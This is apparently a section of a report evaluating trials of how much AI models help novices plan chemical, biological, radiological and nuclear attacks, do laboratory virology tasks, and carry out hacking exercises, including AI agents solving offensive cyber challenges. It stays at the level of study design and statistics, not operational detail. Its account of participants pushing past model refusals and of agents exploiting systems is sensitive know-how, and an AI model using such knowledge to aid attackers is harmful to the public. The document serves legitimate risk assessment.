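Gupta and colleagues, who work mostly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial of a model before its release. They invited over 7,000 people, and 527 took part, each of whom they call a "red team". For most fields, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a limited budget. The attacker's goal was to cause 100 or more casualties in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, and to smuggle material in the nuclear one.

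Each field had three groups. One planned for a day with internet search only, and a second planned for a day with both internet search and the model. The third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on a second day. The researchers used these groups to measure two kinds of uplift. *Generative uplift* is the advantage of people who had the model from the start over people who planned without it. *Revisionist uplift* is the improvement in a person's plan after they revise it with the model.

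The revision comparison is flawed because nobody came back on the second day to revise a plan without the model. People normally improve a draft when they have four more hours to work on it, so part of any improvement could come from the extra time. This would make the model look more helpful than it was.

Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Each plan was read by at least two technical experts and two operational experts, who knew about matters such as terrorist tactics and policing. They scored each stage for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and then estimated whether the whole plan would work.

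The researchers had set the threshold for "material uplift" in advance. At least one measure had to improve in both the generative and the revisionist comparison, and each improvement had to pass two tests:

- It had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, for instance, each would have to reach 0.25%.
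- It had to equal at least 10% of the measure's range. That means one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability.

Three further criteria applied only to work done with the model: whether its instruction reached expert level, whether it gave practical technical guidance, and whether the plans were reliable enough. To judge reliability, the researchers compared the experts' estimates with how often past plots had succeeded.

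| Field | Material uplift | Share rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or material | Threshold from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

In a table comparing uplift studies, Gupta and colleagues describe the model's result as "below threshold overall" but note that the radiological result was slightly above. The radiological result met the material-uplift threshold and all the other criteria, so the model did not pass in every field. Amazon then added training data and updated its content filters to address the problem. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

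The reliability thresholds should also be interpreted with some caution. The radiological threshold is low because only 3 of 42 past plots (7%) led to the use of a weapon, compared with 214 of 387 chemical plots (55%). An estimate of 11% falls far short of the chemical threshold but would have exceeded the radiological one. The radiological finding doesn't depend on this low threshold, because the model also passed the separate test against the control group.

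The graders also disagreed widely about biology. Technical experts gave the model-assisted plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, and operational experts gave them 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower estimate, which put biology below the 4% threshold, but the higher one would have put it well above. Nobody carried out the plans, so there's no way to find out which group was right.

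The biology result may be compatible with the large uplift that Zhang and colleagues found, because a correct answer to a hard question is only a small part of a plan, which also has to cover materials, equipment, production and avoiding the police. A model could answer many more questions correctly without improving the whole plan by a point out of ten. The trials also used different models and safeguards, and Gupta's participants had studied some biology. A result below the threshold doesn't rule out a smaller improvement.

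### How far these trials are an outside check

Zhang and colleagues tested people on eight existing benchmarks, and a sceptic could object that models were already known to do well on them. About 80% of participants with AI asked a model directly for the answer at least once, for example by pasting in the question. When a participant copies a correct answer from the model, their score goes up, but the trial has mostly measured the model again. Any weakness in the questions as a measure of practical skill is then also a weakness in the trial.

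One of the task sets, ABC-Bench, tests models on coding for laboratory robots and designing DNA sequences. Four of the six people who wrote it also worked on the trial. The benchmark and the check on it therefore come partly from the same people, who may share assumptions about which skills matter. This isn't a sign of misconduct, and the researchers who collected the data couldn't see most of the answers.

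A trial made of exam questions can't show whether a novice could do the work the questions describe. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models refuse biology questions, describes uplift studies as directly testing the threat that worries developers, which is too generous to trials of this kind.

Still, the biology novices' improvement with AI wasn't guaranteed. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, models did very well alone, but the people using them did no better than the control group. The novices using AI also often scored well below the models alone, which a benchmark of the models couldn't have shown. On one ABC-Bench task, novices scored zero with or without AI, while every AI agent tested in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) beat the median expert on all three of the benchmark's tasks. Some of those agents may have been newer than the models the novices used,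 but the contrast suggests that a novice using a chatbot can fall well short of what an agent can do.

The control group is just as important. In the Amazon trial, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields, but people with the model wrote materially better plans than the control group, who had a search engine, in only one. Without the control group, Amazon might have concluded that the model added a dangerous capability in all four.

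A trial is much harder to interpret when every participant uses an AI model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. This can show whether Beam adds anything to what Kimi K3 already offers, although 20 people are too few to detect a modest difference. The report also concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. Comparing two models can't establish that by itself, because both might be much better than a search engine. The conclusion would follow only if the plans in both groups were too poor to be useful.

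The objection about exam questions applies less to the planning trials, since a plan has no answer key to copy from and experts have to judge it as a whole. The weakness of these trials is that the experts are predicting what would happen if someone tried the plan, and in biology the Amazon graders' predictions differed widely.

Written results would matter most when someone else does the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary, compares Zhang's trial with a laboratory trial that found no significant effect on completing the work. It describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, in which case the novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less. The commentary calls for a controlled trial of this arrangement, from the written design to the physical result.

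## Trials in a physical biology laboratory

A person working in a laboratory has to choose the right materials, avoid contaminating them and notice when something has gone wrong. A good written answer helps with only part of this. By far the largest trial of AI help with laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. About half had AI and the rest had only the internet. Nine novices completed the main sequence of tasks, four of them with AI.

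### How the trial worked

Most of the researchers belong to Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. They recruited adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five of these novices were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

All participants had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Between 26 June and 22 August, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

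The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, whose odds of answering written tasks correctly rose roughly fourfold, used models of the same generation. The AI group had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the laboratory trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so any lack of help wasn't due to the classifiers.

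For the internet group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. They also stopped participants from getting help from other people. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they couldn't use email or messaging apps.

The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practised pipetting small volumes of liquid, grew human cells (cell culture), assembled pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produced a harmless virus and measured a quantity of RNA. The endpoint was completing the middle three, which were the core tasks. The researchers kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody took a single virus through all the stages.

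Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from the two groups before anyone assessed them. The researchers registered the endpoint before the trial began and wrote the full analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial but before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either result.

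These precautions matter because AI companies helped pay for the trial. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic co-sponsored the work through the Forum, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The Forum also had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues write that the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

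### Results for the whole sequence and for each task

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task, with percentages from the paper and from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* A ratio above 1 favours the AI group.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
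|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The ratio for the core sequence depends on very few people. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18, so the result does not show that AI made novices worse at the work.

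Cell culture came closest to a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.059. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only an advantage from AI. A two-sided test, which could also detect a disadvantage, would have given a higher p-value.

Hong and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that AI did improve cell culture, and some of their results support this. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference. On average, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. That average counts anyone who never succeeded as taking the full 53 days, so the gap partly reflects the AI group's higher success rate. The researchers did not correct for the number of tasks they tested, which makes a chance finding more likely. AI probably helped with cell culture, but the evidence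 is moderate.

The AI group also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, such as starting work, requesting the correct materials and producing a first usable result. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps, apparently because it divides the tasks differently.)

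The count of 21 out of 22 overstates the evidence because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group that starts with a lead will often keep it at every later step. The result also depends on how the researchers define the steps. They had registered a halfway mark for virus production in advance, and 13.0% of people with AI reached it, compared with 13.2% of those without. A statistical analysis of how far each person got in each task estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

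### Why two different intervals both end at 2.62

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had left little usable data for the planned one. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

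The interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence, because they measure different things:

- The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is for completing all three core tasks. It uses only the nine people who did so, and with so few successes the estimate is very imprecise.
- The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is for succeeding at one typical task, including a similar task that wasn't in the trial. It uses every success and failure on all five tasks, so it is much narrower.

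The core-sequence and pooled intervals both have upper ends of about 2.6, which is about 3.3 times the core-sequence estimate of 0.79 but only about 1.85 times the pooled estimate of 1.42. The difference in precision is clearer at the lower ends. The core-sequence result alone is compatible with AI cutting completion by three-quarters, but a reduction that large is very unlikely under the pooled analysis.

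The pooled figure is a better guide to whether AI helped at all. By that estimate, the probability that AI helps with a typical task is 85.5%. But the estimate depends on the tasks being similar enough for success at one to be informative about the others. Most successes were in pipetting and cell culture. Someone trying to make a pathogen would also have to complete the hardest stage, and the trial has little data on that.

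### What the trial could have detected

A trial's *power* is its chance of finding a significant difference when there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The number of people needed in each group, n, is approximately:

n = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the completion rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with AI, and p̄ is the average of the two. The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power.

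With the observed rate of 6.6% without AI and a true rate of 20% with it, p̄ is 13.3%. The first term in the brackets is 1.645 × 0.480 = 0.790 and the second is 0.842 × 0.471 = 0.396. The square of their sum is about 1.41. Dividing this by the squared difference, 0.134² or about 0.018, gives 78 people per group, almost exactly the size of the trial.

AI would have had to triple the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 20%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The actual figure was slightly higher, around 21%, because the trial used Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable with small numbers but a little less sensitive. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

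The researchers' own calculation is similar. They report 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion (a rate of about 12% with AI) and 73% power to detect a tripling (about 17%). A trial would need about 250 people in each group to detect a doubling of the completion rate with 80% power.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of participants would complete the sequence without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference with 90% power. Their assumption of 53% for cell culture without AI was about right. But they had expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at molecular cloning, and only about 18% did. For virus production, they had expected 42%, and about 12% succeeded.

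The result still rules out some large effects. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. If AI had raised completion to 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, and the chance of only four finishing would have been about one in a million.

The interval just includes a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, in the share of novices who completed the sequence. Among 1,000 similar people with similar equipment, that would mean 66 more who completed it. "No significant difference" therefore means that these models didn't transform what these novices could do in eight weeks, but they may still have helped.

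The trial was more sensitive for the easier tasks. In cell culture, it would have had 80% power with an AI success rate of about 74%, a little above the observed 68.8%.

### How participants used the models

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the result can't be explained by people ignoring the models. But some hardly used AI, while the heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks.

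Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. This seems a missed opportunity, because a novice could photograph a dish of cells and ask whether they looked healthy. The figure may be too high, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. The records for Claude, which produced about a quarter of the tokens, did not include uploaded files.

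Participants in both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching somebody than by reading instructions. Over the weeks of the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Molecular cloning is the clearest case of the models themselves failing. Participants had to work out which pieces of DNA and reagents they needed, and the models often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents. A novice who doesn't know what a correct sequence looks like is unlikely to notice such a mistake. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but it was no quicker to request the correct ones.

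Cloning suggests that manual skill alone doesn't explain the gap between written tests and laboratory work. Choosing DNA fragments is largely desk work, and more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling. If wrong answers were a large part of the problem, models that are better at analysing sequences could improve the results even if novices' manual skill stayed the same.

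The researchers also suggest that participants didn't know how to use the models well, and that practice or better training might have produced more uplift. The trial provides only weak evidence on this. People who used more tokens were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the interval was wide (odds ratio 1.39, 0.71–2.73). Heavy users may also have been the people who were struggling most.

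Some conditions made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials. Others made it harder, since participants couldn't ask anyone for advice or study in the evenings. Both groups worked under the same conditions, so these affect the completion rates more obviously than the difference between the groups. A co-author of the trial, writing on METR's website, says it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect, and points out that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

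### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most people who tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people after the trial had started but before the results were known. The respondents included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

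| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual results, although they still expected AI to double the completion rate. The virologists expected AI to add only 10 percentage points, less than the 15 implied by the medians for the whole group, but they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without it. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

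The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Parry and colleagues defined such an outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the results were known and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

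These small changes seem reasonable, because the trial removed only one reason for alarm. An outbreak could also come from laboratory accidents, state programmes or people with more training than the participants. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk estimate rose to 0.7%.

### Two smaller laboratory studies

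*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Over about three days, they tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

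On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Even if AI made no difference, random assignment would give the AI group a first-attempt lead at least this large about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the totals don't show what either group could have done without that help.

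The pilot's observations are more useful than its success rates. In preparatory work, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 version seemed to avoid this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A written exam probably wouldn't reveal either problem.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should focus on describing how people use AI and where they get stuck, rather than on statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much for most laboratory studies to be large enough to reach significance. Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports this, since its records of individual steps are more informative than its nine completions. But a reasonably large comparison group is still needed to estimate how often people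 would have got past the same obstacle without AI.

In the smallest study, run in 2024, Anthropic gave eight people some basic laboratory tasks. Some had a version of Claude and the others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI. That left little room for improvement, so the study couldn't have found much uplift even if Claude was useful. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their core sequence was so hard that almost everybody failed with or without AI.

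Anthropic's more worrying conclusion from its pilot was that *tacit knowledge* might be less of a barrier than many people had thought. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that's hard to put into words, such as how to recognize by eye when cells are ready for the next step. The cell culture result in the larger trial supports this, since 55.3% of novices succeeded with only the internet. The failures in virus production and cloning show that this doesn't extend to the whole process. Succeeding at one technique in a stocked laboratory is much easier than succeeding at several.

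### Whether novices are the right people to test

Critics of the trial argue that it tested the wrong people. If trained people can get more out of a model than novices can, they will benefit from each new model long before novices do, and a government that waits for evidence of uplift in novices will get its warning late. Two past cases give this argument some support. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

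The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to commit mass murder with a pathogen if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, while its 200,000 biology PhDs would include 0.2 on average. The PhDs would be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

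That may not be much if a novice's chance is close to zero. The calculation also assumes that trained people are no more likely than anyone else to want to do this, and it leaves out people in between, such as biology graduates with a year or two of laboratory work. They far outnumber PhDs and might need help with only one or two stages.

The trial itself offers almost no evidence on this question. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI gave a larger benefit in the cell culture task to participants with more biology experience, and found no significant difference. But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so the comparison was between people with very little experience and people with slightly more.

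The co-author who wrote on METR's website accepts much of the criticism. The post describes the trial as a direct test of only one danger, that a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't, and calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now. It argues that the novice trial is also informative about other dangers, partly because models that do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do well on others. This argument is weaker for people than for models, because users differ in their ability to spot a model's mistakes, even if the model's scores rise together across many fields.

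Trials with experts would also be harder to run. According to the post, experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure. Experts also vary far more than novices, since a recent PhD and a professor with 20 years in virology may have little in common. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert alternate between tasks with and without AI, as some of Zhang and colleagues' novices did. They would probably also need to measure time saved or errors avoided, because many experts could complete a standard task without help. Active Site has said its method could be extended to people such as PhD students.

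Despite this objection, the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virus builders within eight weeks, but it provides hardly any evidence about what the same chatbots did for a trained biologist.

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. The first trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to the METR post, which proposes running such trials regularly. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters who had seen the 2025 result what a repeat with newer models would find. The forecasters' median was 7% completion with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Most had forecast too high a rate the first time and may now have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

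## A trial of AI help with hacking, and the same tasks given to AI agents

Repeating a laboratory trial with a new model takes months, but researchers can easily reuse hacking exercises because they run on computers. RAND gave the same set of exercises to people in 2025 and to AI agents in 2026. Most of the people failed the harder exercises, even with AI help. The agents solved every exercise in under an hour.

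### The trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps attackers who aren't experts. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. The group included novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cyber security.

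The researchers gave half of the participants access to AI and the other half none. The AI group used o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots, so they had to carry out the models' suggestions themselves. Participants had eight hours for the challenges.

The researchers arranged CTF-style tasks into three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. A chain might start with identifying the programs running on a machine and end with taking control of it. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

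Completion rates for whole chains generally did not differ significantly between people with and without AI. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so most of the information comes from the easiest one. On that chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants.

A real 18-point gain would be important, but a trial of this size could easily miss it. Suppose that half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and that 20% of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain. An 18-point gain would then mean that about 15 novices finished with AI, compared with 8 without it. The 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 2 points in favour of the group without AI to 38 points in favour of the group with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 38% with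 a two-sided test, a trial would need nearly 100 novices in each group. That is nearly 200 novices, more than the total number of people RAND tested.

The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it is a difference between two uncertain differences. If the technical groups also had about 39 people each, and half of those without AI finished, the gap's margin of error would be about 30 points either way.

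Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the people who finish in each group may differ in skill. Suppose two strong novices without AI finish in four hours each. With AI, two equally strong novices finish in two hours each, and three weaker ones, who would have failed without it, finish in seven hours each. The average with AI is five hours, so AI appears to slow novices down even though it halved the strong ones' time. This kind of bias would make the 2.2 figure underestimate how much AI speeds up novices.

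### Help at the start of an attack

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than improving their performance equally at every stage.

Help at the start may add little to the completion rate. If a chain has five steps and a novice has a 70% chance of passing each one, the chance of finishing is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If AI raises the chance of passing the first step to 90% and changes nothing else, the chance of finishing rises to about 22%.

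But the pattern may partly reflect who reached each question. Everyone attempts the first question, but only people who reach the last one can show whether AI helps with it. If few people reached the later questions, a useful model could appear to help only at the beginning.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future tests concentrate on bottlenecks, the steps where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For example, if four steps of an attack each succeed 90% of the time and a fifth succeeds 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6.6% of the time. Doubling the success rate of the fifth step raises that to about 13%, while making the other four steps certain to succeed raises it only to 10%.

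The models' safeguards also slowed participants down. Half of the AI group had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those people, or about one in five of the group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested chatbots with working safeguards, while the novices in the Cambridge laboratory used models without safety classifiers. People with an unrestricted model might have gained more than RAND's participants.

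### Whether novices gain more than experts

RAND's results are weak evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and more skilled people, an effect called skill-levelling. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found stronger evidence of this in an experiment on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. In the experiment, 24 novices and 24 experts each examined two programs of similar difficulty. Each person had help from AI models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one of the two programs, chosen at random.

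Participants explained in writing how to get a hidden flag from the program, and two researchers scored each explanation out of 8. Basque and colleagues divided each score by the minutes spent. Novices averaged about 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a 98% improvement when calculated from the unrounded averages. Experts did not improve significantly, and the models' answers sometimes misled them about where a program was vulnerable.

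A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean novices understood more. Someone who picks up a few easy points and stops early can have a higher rate than someone who works for two hours and understands the whole program. The experiment also tested only comprehension, since participants couldn't run the programs or attack anything.

Competition results also show larger gains among weaker teams, but the largest set of these results comes from *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a marketing briefing by Hack The Box, which sells cyber security training for people and AI systems. The briefing compares 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams in a 72-hour competition in November 2025. Hack The Box calls the comparison "controlled", but it did not assign teams to AI at random, so the AI teams may already have been more skilled or more motivated.

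In the competition, 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Hack The Box puts the AI teams' solve rate at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The 3.2 figure averages the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that hardly any human team solved can raise it a lot. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7.

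Some of the narrowing at the top is also unavoidable, because a team that already solves 60% of the challenges can't do more than 1.67 times as well. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team.

The speed figures are harder to interpret. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster among all teams that solved challenges, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that they were marginally slower on average. The figures may differ because Hack The Box compared median times for each challenge. Both leave out the teams that failed, as RAND's ratios do.

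AI may also affect how much people learn over several years, which an eight-hour trial can't measure. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) draws on student hacking competitions from 2021 to 2026. New entrants in 2026 were better prepared than in any earlier year, but students who returned after AI tools became widely available improved at nearly half the previous rate. CyLab Academy also found that students solved problems faster, and it considers AI the most plausible main cause, though it had no comparison group without AI.

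### The retest with agents

In June 2026, a month after the trial, RAND published its retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only to deal with hung processes. These models were publicly available, unlike Claude Mythos Preview.

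In one case, a model used another model's earlier progress on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. It also means that at least one attempt didn't begin with a clean target, so its time and cost underestimate what the whole attack would take.

The retest shows that an agent in 2026 could complete exercises that most people using chatbots had failed in 2025, but it doesn't show why. The models were newer, they ran commands themselves instead of advising a person, and RAND's researchers had replaced the participants. Any of these changes could have improved the results.

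### Newer models or a different way of using them

The best evidence for separating the model's effect from the agent's comes from a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 competitors an AI assistant with a choice of three Claude models. They also ran the same models on the same challenges using four agent programs. Two of these, the NYU agent and the Cybench agent, came from academic research on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The others were Claude Code and a company's proprietary security assistant.

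| Agent program | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | 1 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| NYU agent | 3 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Claude Code | 3 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Proprietary agent | 3 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Claude Code solved 3 challenges with Haiku 3.5 and 11 with Sonnet 4.5. Switching Sonnet 4.5 from Cybench's agent program to the proprietary one raised the number solved from 3 to 12. The choice of program made little difference with Haiku 3.5, so the largest gains required both a capable model and a good agent program.

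Most of the human teams did worse than the best agents, even though they had access to the same three models. The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 would have come second in the competition. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95 in fees. Each agent could try a challenge up to three times, with a larger budget each time.

Tang and colleagues examined 2,299 chat messages to find out where people had gone wrong. Most participants had expected to work by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Participants typically ran a suggested command and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought these users were mostly passing messages between the model and the computer. An agent runs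 the commands and reads the output itself, without leaving out error messages.

Skilled people could still improve an agent's results. The proprietary agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two of them with occasional human help. In one, the agent had wasted its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, on a machine without one. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to examine the code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, steps a novice might not have known to take.

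Everyone in the study had AI, so the competition was not an uplift trial. The assistant also had some tools of its own, so using it differed somewhat from using an ordinary chatbot. Even so, the results suggest that RAND's use of an agent was an important reason for the improvement. Claude Code solved 8 of the 17 challenges with Opus 4.1, one of the models that RAND's participants had used as a chatbot. RAND could learn more, without recruiting anyone, by giving its own challenges to Claude Code with Opus 4.1. If the older model also solved them all, the newer models could not be the main explanation.

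Other measurements also suggest that model progress explains only part of the difference between the trial and the retest. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measures hacking tasks by how long they take human experts, and estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. RAND's participants had the models of August 2025, and the retest used those of April 2026. The trend implies that, after those eight months, models could complete tasks about 2.6 times as long (2 to the power of 8/5.7).

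Raising the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens increased the task length from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 3.4 times. That is a bigger increase than eight months of progress would bring at the recent rate. An agent can easily use millions of tokens, which would be hard for a person copying commands into a chatbot for eight hours.

### Whether novices could do the same

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without any cyber expertise can now solve all the challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code. They add that it is reasonable to assume that novices can, "very soon, if not now", exploit many systems whose owners haven't installed the fixes for known flaws.

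The claim about the challenges is plausible because the researchers used simple prompts. But they knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognize a hung process and restart it. Some novices might give up when a process hangs, or accept a model's false report of success. Others might not manage the installation, though Sperisen and colleagues note that a chatbot can help with that.

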